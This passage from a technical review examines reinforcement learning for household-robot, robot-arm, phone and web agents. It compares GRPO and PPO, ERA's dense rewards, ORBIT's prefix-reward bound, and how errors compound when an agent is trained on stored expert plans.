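In about 66% of groups, then, every reward is 0 and GRPO gets no gradient from the rewards. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) call these all-fail groups in *When Every Rollout Fails*. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate and G is the group size.

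| Success rate | All eight fail | Mixed results | All eight succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| 5% | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| 20% | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 99% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 0% | 57% | 43% |

These figures assume that every task is equally hard. If the agent succeeds half the time on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, its average success rate is still 5%, but about 90% of its groups contain no success.

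Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, observed the problem in ALFWorld, a text environment of household tasks. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model started with a 4.1% success rate, and early in training every attempt failed in most groups. The policy gave most of its probability to actions that changed little in the room. Those actions made the groups fail, and the failed groups supplied no gradient to make the actions less likely.

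The model does learn from the mixed groups. At a 5% success rate, most of them contain exactly one success, which gets an advantage of +2.65, while the seven failures get −0.38 each. As with written plans, every step gets its episode's advantage, so GRPO also reinforces any pointless steps in the successful episode.

### Resampling and rescoring failed groups

A common remedy is to filter out groups whose episodes all have the same result. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) uses such a filter in its success-only baseline for robot control. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) also refills the batch, so that every update has 64 mixed groups of eight episodes. At a 5% success rate, filling the batch would take about 190 groups, or 1,520 episodes, to get 512 usable ones.

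Filtering alone doesn't always help. Zang and colleagues saw one model's training collapse around step 400 without the filter, but the filter made much less difference in two other set-ups. In experiments on ALFWorld by Yang, Cai and colleagues, a resampling algorithm, which keeps sampling until a group has mixed results, reached 84.9% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, against 72.8% for GRPO.

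The paper's own method avoids the extra sampling by ranking the failures. When every episode in a group fails, it scores each one by the share of steps that led to an observation the agent had not yet seen in that episode. An agent that looks in eight cabinets scores higher than one that keeps opening and closing the same cabinet. The method raised GRPO's success rate only from 72.8% to 74.5%, which is within the variation between runs. The gain was larger for GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps, which rose from 86.7% to 92.2%.

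However, new observations do not necessarily mean progress. Yang, Cai and colleagues resumed 246 pairs of failed episodes from where they had stopped and allowed each episode 25 more steps. The episodes with more new observations succeeded 4.5% of the time and the others 3.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the progress of failed robot episodes by comparing them with successful ones in the same batch, which requires at least one success. Hou and colleagues use a stronger model, which picks a point in a failed episode and writes a few turns from there. The current policy then tries to finish the task, and training reinforces the inserted turns that led to success. This method scored 2.8 to 9.8 points higher than GRPO on software and web-research tasks. To use it in a household simulator, researchers would have to restore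 the room to its state at the chosen point or replay the actions that led there.

### ERA's three-part reward

Chen and colleagues instead give rewards during the episode. The reward at turn t is

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{success}} + r_t^{\text{subgoal}} + r_t^{\text{behavior}}.$$

| Component | EB-ALFRED | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +4 when all goal conditions hold | +3 when the task is complete |
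| Subgoal | +1 the first time each goal condition holds | +1 the first time the gripper comes close to each target object |
| Behaviour | −0.5 for an action the simulator cannot execute | +0.5 for an accurate description of the scene, −0.5 for a poor one |

Suppose one agent washes the mug but runs out of turns before it finds the coffee maker, while another never finds the mug and twice tries to open a cabinet that is already open. A success-only reward gives both agents 0, but ERA's rule gives the first +1 and the second −1.

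The subgoals come from the simulator's internal state. EB-ALFRED defines each task in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal notation that lists conditions such as "the mug is clean" and "the mug is in the coffee maker". The program looks up these conditions, while the agent has only its camera and the text feedback. For the robot arm, the program reads the exact coordinates of the gripper and the objects. Live rewards therefore depend on hand-written rules and privileged information, much as stored-answer rewards do.

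One of ERA's rules shares a weakness with step matching. To score a scene description, the program lists the objects from left to right and compares the model's list with the true one, position by position. A model that leaves out the leftmost object but describes the rest correctly can get every position wrong.

ERA differs mainly in that most of its reward depends on what the agent's actions did to the world. The table below applies ERA's EB-ALFRED rule to the five plans for putting a mug and a plate on the table. It assumes one goal condition for each object and an agent that carries out each plan unchanged. The totals leave out discounting.

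| Plan | Does it complete the task? | LCS reward | ERA's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | Yes | 1 | 6 |
| Plate first, then mug | Yes | 0.5 | 6 |
| An unnecessary "find a sink", then the reference | Yes | 1 | 6 |
| Reference without its last step | No | 0.875 | 1 |
| Reference without "pick up the mug" | No | 0.875 | 0.5 |

All three successful plans now score far above both failures. In the last plan, the agent loses half a point when it tries to put down a mug it isn't holding, then earns a point for the plate.

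The values for the robot arm look less sound. Chen and colleagues recommend that the success reward exceed the total an agent can collect from the other components. But the success reward here is 3 points, and an agent that describes the scene accurately on all 15 turns collects 7.5 without completing the task. An agent that finishes on turn 5 gets only 5.5, made up of 2.5 for its descriptions and 3 for success. ERA's discount of 0.99 per turn hardly changes this. Success rates rose during training, so the agent evidently did not learn to stall, although the reward did not discourage stalling.

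### What the dense rewards added

Chen and colleagues trained versions of ERA with different parts of the reward and tested them on the Common Sense and Spatial Awareness subsets, which they kept out of live training. The first row gives the success rate before any reinforcement learning.

| Reward | EB-ALFRED | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 47% | 32.3% |
| Success only | 46% | 41.7% |
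| Success and subgoals | 49% | 42.8% |
| Success and behaviour | 47% | 41.7% |
| All three | 60% | 43.8% |

On EB-ALFRED, live training with a success-only reward did not improve results on unseen tasks, while adding the dense rewards raised the result from 46% to 60%. On EB-Manipulation, the success reward alone produced most of the improvement, and the dense rewards added 2.1 points, or about two tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that arm tasks need dense rewards less because they are shorter. The shortest take four or five steps, so the final reward comes soon after the action that earned it. The oddly weighted description reward may also explain the small gain, since adding it to the success reward changed nothing.

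On EB-ALFRED, the subgoal reward alone added 3 points and the behaviour reward alone added 1, but together they added 14. Chen and colleagues call this synergy. They report one result per setting, each measured on 100 tasks. The difference between two such results has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 14-point gain is probably real, but the gains of 1 and 3 points could easily be chance, which makes the size of the synergy uncertain.

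Dense rewards can also do harm if the algorithm is GRPO, which rescales rewards within a group of attempts at the same task. If eight episodes fail with equal rewards, except that one loses half a point for an invalid action, GRPO gives that episode an advantage of −2.65. This has the same magnitude as the advantage of a lone success, and it does not depend on the size of the penalty. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves that this amplification occurs in all-fail groups and links it to catastrophic failures in training. ERA uses PPO, which does not rescale rewards within a group.

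### One value estimate per turn

In ERA, PPO's value function V receives the turn's input x_t, made up of the image, the instruction and the recent history, and returns one number. The first step in computing an advantage is to measure how much better or worse the turn went than expected:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$$

Suppose the agent stands at the sink with a dirty mug, and V estimates its future reward at 2. Washing the mug earns 1 point and leads to a situation where V is 2.5. With γ at 0.99, δ is 1 + 0.99 × 2.5 − 2, or about +1.48. If the agent instead attempts something impossible, it loses 0.5 points and the situation stays the same, so δ is −0.5 + 0.99 × 2 − 2, or −0.52.

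The advantage of the turn then adds up this surprise and all later ones in the episode, with decreasing weights:

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

T is the last turn, and λ controls how quickly the weights fall. ERA also sets λ to 0.99, so a surprise 20 turns later still has a weight of 0.67. The turn that finds the mug can therefore receive credit for the coffee maker at the end. Every token the model wrote in a turn receives the same advantage A_t, but different turns in an episode can receive different advantages, even if the episode fails.

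The usual approach with language models is to estimate a value at every token. An ERA response in EB-ALFRED is roughly 160 tokens long, and the simulated kitchen doesn't change until the model has finished writing. The value function would therefore have to learn how much each token contributes to completing the task. Replacing per-token estimates with one per turn raised success on unseen tasks from 48% to 60% on EB-ALFRED and from 35.4% to 43.8% on EB-Manipulation. A scheme that combines both levels reached 50% and 37.5%, respectively.

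The token-level run on EB-ALFRED used all three rewards but finished only one point above SFT on the unseen tasks. Live training improved the agent on those tasks only when it used both the dense rewards and the turn-level values.

Zang and colleagues made a similar comparison for robot arms. Their model outputs chunks of several motor commands, and estimating one value per command worked consistently better than estimating one per chunk. The finer unit worked better here, whereas ERA's is coarser than a token. The two results agree if the best unit for a value estimate is the smallest one that changes the physical situation, since a single motor command moves the arm but a single token of reasoning does not.

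### A one-step summary of the past

An agent needs a record of what it has done to avoid repeating steps, such as washing the same mug twice. After SFT but before live training, ERA's model succeeded on only 2% of unseen EB-ALFRED tasks when its prompt contained no history. But keeping the full history takes a lot of compute, because the prompt grows with every turn and live training has to process it again each time.

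ERA therefore keeps only one previous turn, consisting of the model's reasoning, its action and the simulator's feedback. SFT trains the model to include a reflection that summarizes the episode so far. Each reflection can draw on the one before it, so information from turn 3 can still be present at turn 20.

With this summary, the model succeeded on 47% of the unseen tasks with an average input of 217 tokens. With five turns of history, it succeeded on 46% and used 680 tokens. When Chen and colleagues removed the reflections from the history, the success rate was 40% with one turn and 37% with five. They made these comparisons after SFT alone. Live training could improve the summaries further, because the tokens of each reflection receive their turn's advantage, which includes credit for any later success the reflection helped produce.

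### PPO against GRPO in robot control

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, tested whether GRPO suits robot arms as well as language models. They trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language-action model, to pick up an object in simulation and put it on a plate. The reward was 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it correctly. They ran each experiment with two random seeds, and PPO outperformed every version of GRPO they tried.

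Their hypothesized explanation is that every action changes the robot's situation, which may make GRPO's advantage estimates unstable. Suppose, for example, that in one episode the arm knocks the object aside at step 5, recovers it and places it at step 30. In GRPO's usual form, the knock and the recovery get the same positive advantage. A value function gives a low estimate for the situation after the knock, so the recovery gets a larger advantage than the knock.

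Different starting positions could also have hurt GRPO, because an episode with an easy start can beat the group's average without better actions. Liu, Gao and colleagues tested a version in which all episodes in a group began from the same state, and it still performed worse than PPO. A shared start makes the group's average a fair baseline for the first action, but by step 15 the episodes have reached different states, so the comparison is less fair for later actions.

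They also reduced the memory needed for PPO's value function by attaching a small network to the policy network. A separate value model earned similar rewards but needed 83% more memory.

Later comparisons had mixed results. The table shows success rates from Zang and colleagues on 25 simulated pick-and-place tasks, and from Yang, Cai and colleagues on ALFWorld. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs chunks of commands.

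| Work | Model | Before training | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zang and colleagues | OpenVLA | 53.9% | 84.4% | 96.1% |
| Zang and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | 28.1% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| Yang, Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 4.1% | 72.8% | 54.4% |
| Yang, Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 14.8% | 77.6% | 80.4% |

The robot-arm results also show PPO ahead, but they are not independent evidence because the two teams share authors and used the same simulator. In the 2026 ALFWorld results, PPO trails by 18 points with the smaller model, and there is no clear difference with the larger one. ALFWorld agents choose among text commands, so these results are more relevant to household planners than to arm control. A small model that rarely succeeds may also learn a poor value function, which would remove PPO's advantage.

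GRPO can still work very well on robot arms. Zang and colleagues used it to train one model on 130 tasks from LIBERO, another set of simulated arm tasks, and success rose from 42.1% to 98.1%. *RL Bootstrapping of OpenVLA-OFT for a Novel Robot Embodiment* (2026) first trained a model with PPO, reaching 34.3% on four movement instructions, then continued with GRPO and reached 53.5%. The second figure also reflects more training, so the comparison doesn't show which algorithm is better. For arm control, PPO is the better-supported choice where training a value function is practical, but GRPO with a success-only reward is a reasonable option if the model already succeeds fairly often.

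### The need for a warm start

Neither algorithm can reinforce success that never occurs. PPO can learn from a failed episode if its value function predicted a higher return, but if no episode has ever succeeded, a success-only reward has been the same every time, so the value function has no basis for predicting a higher return.

Chen and colleagues tried live training on the 3-billion-parameter base model without SFT. The model scored 0 on every task before training and still scored 0 afterward, despite ERA's dense rewards. A penalty for invalid actions can teach a model to avoid them, but avoiding them is not enough to complete a task such as finding, washing and placing a mug.

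*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found the same pattern on a synthetic reasoning task. Four training methods, including one that rewards intermediate progress, stayed at zero success when the initial model never solved the task. All four learned on an easier version that the initial model solved about 20% of the time.

Before training through live interaction, ERA gets a warm start by learning from stored answers. For EB-ALFRED, the stored data includes 913 recorded episodes, to which GPT-4o added step-by-step reasoning, and about 48,000 exercises built from ALFRED's expert action sequences. In these exercises, the model fills in a missing action or puts a shuffled plan back in order.

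Better training in this first stage led to higher final scores on both benchmarks, but to a larger gain from live training only on EB-ALFRED. On unseen EB-ALFRED tasks, live training raised the score of a model that had seen only the recorded actions from 32% to 36%, and that of a model also trained on reasoning and exercises from 47% to 60%. On EB-Manipulation, the weaker model improved from 7.3% to 21.9% and the stronger one from 32.3% to 43.8%.

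How much warm-up a model needs depends on what it can already do. The original OpenVLA did poorly on the pick-and-place task of Liu, Gao and colleagues, but it had already trained on a large collection of robot data. Fine-tuning it on 140 demonstrations roughly halved the simulator steps PPO needed, but the model eventually earned similar rewards without this warm-up. Zang and colleagues report that GRPO reached high success rates even on tasks where their model began at about 3% success. At that rate, 78% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, but the other 22% would be enough to start training.

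## How training on stored answers departs from doing the task

A planner trained on stored answers can score well in training and still fail in a kitchen for two reasons. First, the reward measures how closely its plan matches one stored plan, although any plan that works is acceptable. Second, the planner trains on situations from an expert's episodes, but in the kitchen it has to handle situations produced by its own earlier actions. A better scoring rule can reduce the first problem, but the planner would still be training only on the expert's situations.

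### ORBIT's bound on the reward gap

Wu and colleagues argue that ORBIT's prefix reward can replace the reward from a simulator. Their proof compares the two rewards for a written plan y, given a fixed prompt that includes the scene, the instruction and the action history. The prefix reward is n(n+1)/(k(k+1)) when the first n actions match a reference of length k, and the environment reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

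The proof calls the largest difference between the two rewards δ. A valid plan that departs from the reference early creates a large difference, because it earns 1 from the environment and little or nothing from the prefix rule. So does a failed plan that matches everything except the last action, which earns 0 from the environment and (k−1)/(k+1) from the prefix rule. If n_min is the shortest matching prefix among all valid plans, then

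$$\delta \le \max\left\{1-\frac{n_{\min}(n_{\min}+1)}{k(k+1)},\ \frac{k-1}{k+1}\right\}.$$

Wu and colleagues then assume that training finds the policy with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between two policies' probabilities, which is 0 when the policies are identical. The number β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy under this objective has a known form:

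$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

Training therefore multiplies each plan's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Replacing one reward with the other changes r by at most δ, so the exponent and the logarithm of the rescaling factor each change by at most δ/β. The log ratio between the best policies under the two rewards is therefore at most 2δ/β, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

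A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, converts this into a limit on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event:

$$\lVert \pi^{*}_{\text{prefix}}-\pi^{*}_{\text{env}}\rVert_{TV} \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}} \le \sqrt{\delta/\beta}$$

Success at the task is one such event, so a small value here would guarantee that training on the prefix reward costs little success.

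### The bound with numbers in it

For the mug and plate, the plate-first plan shares no prefix with the eight-step reference, so n_min is 0, δ is 1 and the bound is √(1/β). Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if β exceeds 1. Even if the plate-first plan were ruled out, β would still have to exceed 0.78, because the failed plan that lacks only its last step makes the limit on δ 7/9. The bound is strong only near the end of an episode. When one action remains and only one action is valid, the two rewards agree and δ is 0.

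Training also hardly changes a model when β is above 1. At β = 1, training raises the probability of a plan with a reward of 1, relative to a plan with a reward of 0, by a factor of only 2.7. Even with the environment reward, a model that starts out writing successful plans 10% of the time would write them 23% of the time at the optimum.

ORBIT's hyperparameter table lists a KL coefficient of 0.0, but the bound divides by β, so it is undefined at that value. Wu and colleagues write β with the subscript "eff", apparently for "effective", but specify only that it is greater than 0. They may have GRPO's rescaling in mind. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the penalty in units of reward is the coefficient times that standard deviation, which is still 0 when the coefficient is 0. Alternatively, the limit on each update and the choice to stop after 450 updates may keep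 the model near its starting point, much as a penalty would. The paper does not estimate how large a β that would amount to.

We can also compare the bound with the true distance in a small example. Suppose a model starts with equal probabilities for three plans: the reference, the plate-first plan, and the reference without its last step. The table shows the best policy under each reward.

| β | Success with prefix reward | Success with environment reward | True distance | Bound |
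|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 84% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 100% | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 10 |

As β falls, the bound gets looser but the difference in success disappears. The distance between the two policies stays at 0.50 because one writes only the mug-first plan, while the other uses both orders equally. But the reference has the highest prefix reward and is also a valid plan, so a model that optimises the prefix reward far enough ends up writing a plan that works. This argument defends ORBIT better than the bound does, since it doesn't need a large β.

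The defence has limits. A single model cannot reach the optimum for every prompt, and in a new room it has to rely on what it has learned about plans in general. Until it reaches the optimum, it also learns from a reward that is higher for the failed plan than for the plate-first plan. If training removes the plate-first plan altogether, the agent may have no alternative when it can see the plate but can't find the mug.

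### Treating a mismatch as weak evidence

*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in agents that operate phone apps and websites. These agents have no body, but they work much like a household planner. They look at an image, choose an action such as a tap, and get a new image. *GUI-Libra* calls a stored-answer reward "partially verifiable" because a match shows that an action was right, but an action that doesn't match may also be right.

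One remedy shrinks the negative advantages that GRPO gives to sampled actions that don't match the stored one. If seven of eight sampled actions match, the eighth is probably a mistake, and training penalises it almost as usual. If only one matches, the others may include valid alternatives, so training penalises them less. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate from 39.1% to 42.6% on AndroidWorld, a set of live phone tasks, and from 22.2% to 24.4% on a set of web tasks. The AndroidWorld gain is about four tasks, and the method proved sensitive to its settings.

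The KL penalty had a clearer effect. Without it, training reward kept rising while test success fell. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 25.2% on AndroidWorld with a coefficient of 0.001, compared with 21.7% without the penalty and 20.0% with a coefficient of 0.05. A small penalty therefore seems to help, but its coefficient is hundreds of times too small for ORBIT's bound to give any guarantee.

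### How errors compound

ORBIT's proof holds the prompt fixed, so it does not cover the distribution mismatch between the situations the expert encountered, which the agent sees in training, and those the agent's own actions lead to at test time.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the classic analysis of what this difference can cost. Suppose a learner copies an expert, disagrees with it at a fraction ε of the expert's situations, and then acts alone for H steps, each worth up to one point. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) summarises the result, the learner falls short of the expert by at most about

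$$\min\{H,\ \varepsilon H^2\}.$$

The loss can grow with the square of the task's length because one mistake can ruin every step after it. In a task of H steps with an error rate of ε per step, the first mistake happens at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). A learner that never recovers loses that step and all later ones, H−t+1 in total. With an error rate of 1%, it loses an average of 2.0 steps out of 20, but 7.2 out of 40. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average losses would be 0.2 and 0.4 steps.

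For a task that counts only if the agent finishes it, the corresponding calculation is simpler. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and fails if it gets any step wrong, completes a 20-step task with probability

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
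| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

These figures are too pessimistic if the agent can recover from mistakes. If it corrects half of them and has enough steps left, its success rate on the 20-step task rises from 36% to 60%. If it corrects four in five, the rate reaches 82%. A failed attempt to pick up a mug uses one turn and produces a line of feedback, so a planner has a good chance to correct it. The planner can't correct an irreversible action, such as slicing the only apple.

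The figures are also too low if some of the steps marked wrong are valid alternatives missing from the stored plan, or if mistakes cluster in certain tasks. An agent with 100% accuracy on half of its tasks and 90% on the other half also averages 95% per step, but it completes 56% of 20-step tasks. But accuracy measured with the expert's history in the prompt may overstate the agent's accuracy when the prompt contains its own history.

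Stored-answer training gives a planner little practice in recovering from mistakes, because the expert's histories contain few of them. ORBIT's SFT stage may provide some of this practice, since the successful episodes it copies can include failed actions.

One of ORBIT's test episodes shows how recovery can look better than it is. The task, in EB-Habitat, was to move a ball to the sofa. The agent went to the TV stand and tried to pick up the ball, but the ball was not there. It went to the TV stand again and failed again. Its third plan was to "navigate to the floor", which is not an available action, but it labelled this step with the number of the action for going to table 1. The simulator ran the action with that number, the ball was on table 1, and the agent completed the task. Wu and colleagues present the episode as an example of replanning, but the agent found the ball by luck.

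### An expert that labels the learner's mistakes

The classic cure is to collect training data in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced a method called DAgger for this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes its loop:

1. A mixture of the expert and the current learner acts in the environment.
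2. The expert labels each situation they reach with the action it would have taken there.
3. The new labels join all the data from earlier rounds, and the learner trains on the whole set.

If the learner opens the fridge while looking for a mug, the expert might label the correct next action as going to the sink, and the next version of the learner is trained on that example of what to do in front of an open fridge. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods.

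DAgger's advantage over copying depends on how much reward a single mistake loses. Let μ be the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let H be the length of the task. DAgger's bound on lost reward grows with μH, while the older bound for copying grows with H². If the expert can always recover with little loss, DAgger's bound grows only in proportion to H, but if one mistake can ruin the whole episode, μ can be as large as H and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, querying an expert cannot improve on simple copying.

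DAgger also needs an expert that can respond to any situation. In ALFRED, the planning program that produced the reference plans could perhaps do this, but collecting its labels would require running the simulator, which stored-answer training is meant to avoid. ORBIT's model learns from its own wrong plans, but never from the situations those plans would have led to.

### Why copying may compound less than the old theory implies

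*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) challenges the view that copying an expert must scale badly with task length. The older analysis counts the learner's actions that differ from the expert's, while this paper analyses the log loss, which SFT minimises. Summed over an episode, the log loss is the negative log of the probability that the learner would choose the expert's entire sequence of actions, so a low total means that whole episodes are likely to match.

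For an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, they show that the learner's shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. The length H does not appear. If the only reward is 1 for success, R is 1 and the guarantee is the same for a 10-step task as for a 100-step one. If every step can earn a point, R equals H, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length, where the older analysis had it growing with the square.

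This implies that, with the same number of demonstrations, accuracy per step should improve as tasks get longer, because each demonstration contains more steps to learn from. The arithmetic of 95% accuracy over 20 steps still holds. In two experiments, with a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow with episode length.

The result holds only if the learner uses the same policy at every step, as a language model does, and the candidate policies include the expert's. ALFRED's references probably break the second condition, because a policy that sees only camera images cannot reliably copy a planning program with complete information about the room. The result also applies more directly to SFT than to reinforcement learning. The older, less favourable analysis is a better fit for reinforcement learning that rewards exactly matching the next action,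 because that reward measures the same thing as the analysis's count of mismatches.

Foster and colleagues write that interaction probably helps in practice, and that the assumptions of current theory are too coarse to explain the benefits.

### Both gaps in one inequality

Yang, Wu and colleagues combine the two gaps in one formula. It uses three quantities:

- M is the probability that the model chooses the stored action, averaged over the stored situations.
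- η is the probability that it chooses a different action that is also valid.
- C compares how often the agent meets a situation at a given step with how often that situation occurs in the data, and takes the largest such ratio.

If every failed episode contains at least one invalid action, and the agent never enters a situation that is missing from the data, its success rate J over H steps satisfies

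$$J \ge 1 - H\,C\,(1 - M - \eta).$$

A test on logged data measures only M, not the other two terms in the formula. Suppose one model chooses the stored action 80% of the time, another valid action 19% of the time and a wrong action 1% of the time, while a second model chooses the stored action 85% of the time and a wrong action 15% of the time. The second model scores better on logged data but makes 15 times as many mistakes. By the same formula, stored answers suit mathematics because H is 1 and usually only one final answer is right, so η is 0.

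Like ORBIT's bound, the formula is more useful for identifying what affects success than for predicting actual success rates. In a dataset of 20-step tasks, a given starting scene makes up a twentieth of its task's records, but the agent meets it at the first step of every attempt. The ratio C is therefore at least about 20, even for a perfect copy of the expert. For a model whose actions are valid 99% of the time, the guaranteed minimum success rate would be 1 − 20 × 20 × 0.01, or −3. The second assumption is also hard to meet in a kitchen, since an expert's episodes rarely include the results of a novice's mistakes.

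### Measurements from driving

Researchers on self-driving cars have long compared a model's score on recorded data with how well it drives. In an open-loop test, the model proposes a path for a recorded scene, and a program scores the path, often by its distance from the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the model drives the car, usually in a simulator. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reports that Codevilla and colleagues tested 45 models both ways. Even the best open-loop measures only loosely predicted how often a model reached its destination, how far it got, and how far it drove between infractions.

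More recent evidence suggests that much of the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop results comes from the scoring rule. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that scores collisions, route progress and other aspects of good driving, with those on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. For the eight methods with complete results on both, the rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. Earlier studies had found no reliable correlation between closed-loop driving performance and distance from the recorded path.

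NAVSIM still takes its situations from recordings, so this comparison suggests that a scoring rule closer to what matters in driving can predict fairly well how a method will drive, without live interaction. But eight methods are a small sample, and some changed places between the two rankings. The collision score alone had a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for the progress score. A very cautious car avoids collisions in a short recorded scene, but in the simulator it loses points for driving slowly and running out of time.

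Recorded traffic also cannot respond to the car. *iPad* (2025), a driving-planner paper, compared 20 saved versions of its model and found that those with better collision scores on recordings tended to drive worse in the simulator. It suggests this may be because the recorded cars follow their original paths whatever the planner does. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this lack of feedback as one reason the two kinds of test disagree, along with testing in the expert's situations and penalizing valid alternatives. A household planner mostly avoids this problem because objects such as mugs don't move on their own.

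### Measurements from phone and web agents

Agents that operate phones and websites are a closer match for household planners because they choose one discrete action at a time. *UItron* (2025) tested three existing models on recorded tasks in Chinese apps. The models chose the stored action at 75% to 80% of steps, but did so at every step in only 22% to 33% of tasks.

*UItron* also compared one of these models' results with live use on similar tasks. The model matched the full recording in 29.3% of tasks, but completed 38.9% when it could act freely. *UItron* attributes the difference to the model recovering from mistakes in live use, whereas any wrong step in the recorded test fails the whole task. Some of the difference could also come from valid routes that differ from the recording. Either way, a calculation that counts a task as failed after any mismatch would have underestimated this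 model.

Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-S1*, measured what happens when training improves accuracy on logged steps. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with SFT and another with GRPO and a stored-answer reward, both with the expert's history in the prompt. The first column of results shows accuracy on logged steps, and the others show success in live tests.

| Training | Logged steps | AndroidWorld | AITW-Gen | AITW-Web | MiniWob++ |
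|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 14.9% | 50.5% | 28.8% | 54.0% |
| SFT | 56.1% | 21.7% | 58.9% | 28.5% | 46.7% |
| GRPO with stored answers | 59.0% | 15.7% | 54.6% | 19.8% | 53.3% |

GRPO produced the best accuracy on logged steps, but it changed the AndroidWorld result by only about one task out of 116. On AITW-Web, the model completed about 13 fewer of the 150 tasks than before training. SFT gained less on logged steps but did better than GRPO in three of the four live tests.

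Lu and colleagues partly blame the history in the prompt, which contains the expert's actions during training but the model's own outputs during use. To test this, they built a measure that keeps the recorded screens but lets the model's own outputs accumulate in the history, and stops when the model first departs from the expert. Across the models they compared, this measure accounted for 93% of the variation in AndroidWorld success, compared with 47% for accuracy on logged steps. This suggests that the history matters even when the screens are the expert's. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the history's effect, because the new measure also scores how far a model gets through a whole task, which is closer to what AndroidWorld measures. Lu and colleagues also train with histories of the model's own outputs, patching them where the model departs from the expert.

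Yang, Wu and colleagues provide strong evidence that stored-answer training can improve live performance. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 13.0% on AndroidWorld after SFT and 25.2% after GRPO with stored answers, without any live training. They started from an SFT model and used 40,000 filtered steps, while Lu and colleagues applied GRPO directly to the base model and used a much smaller dataset. Stored-answer training can thus produce large gains in execution or almost none, depending on the model's prior training and the data.

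Yang, Wu and colleagues also checked how well accuracy on logged steps predicted AndroidWorld success across saved versions of their models. The correlation was 0.89 for versions trained with a KL penalty and 0.63 for those without. The p-value they give for the second figure implies only about 14 versions, so chance could explain part of the difference. The difference still fits their account, because a model that stays close to its starting point is less likely to enter unfamiliar situations or to learn the quirks of the stored answers.

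*UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes policies trained only on stored data as brittle in unexpected intermediate states, and reports adding a stage of live interaction to address this. It mentions the brittleness mainly to motivate that stage, so the controlled comparisons above are better evidence of the gap.

### Fewer and longer decisions

Wu and colleagues answer the argument about compounding errors by pointing out that ORBIT outputs several actions at once, so it makes fewer separate decisions. It completes a task in 4.17 evaluation steps on average, compared with 13.76 for policies trained live that choose one action at a time. At 95% accuracy per decision, four decisions would all be correct about 81% of the time, and fourteen about 49%.

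A decision that contains five actions is harder to get right than one that contains a single action. If each action is right 95% of the time, all five actions in a block are right 77% of the time. Four such blocks are all right 36% of the time, the same rate as for 20 separate actions. Grouping actions therefore reduces errors only if it makes the individual actions more accurate.

ORBIT's experiments suggest that an agent does modestly better when it carries out a whole plan than when it replans after every action. Wu and colleagues tested their whole-plan model both ways on EB-ALFRED. It averaged 72.4% when it carried out each plan until the task was complete or something went wrong, and 70.0% when it carried out only the first action before planning again. After SFT alone, the averages were 57.3% and 52.0%. They suggest that a model writing a block of actions is less likely to forget what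 it has just done. However, the agent doesn't look at the room between actions unless one fails, so it can miss a change that doesn't cause an error.

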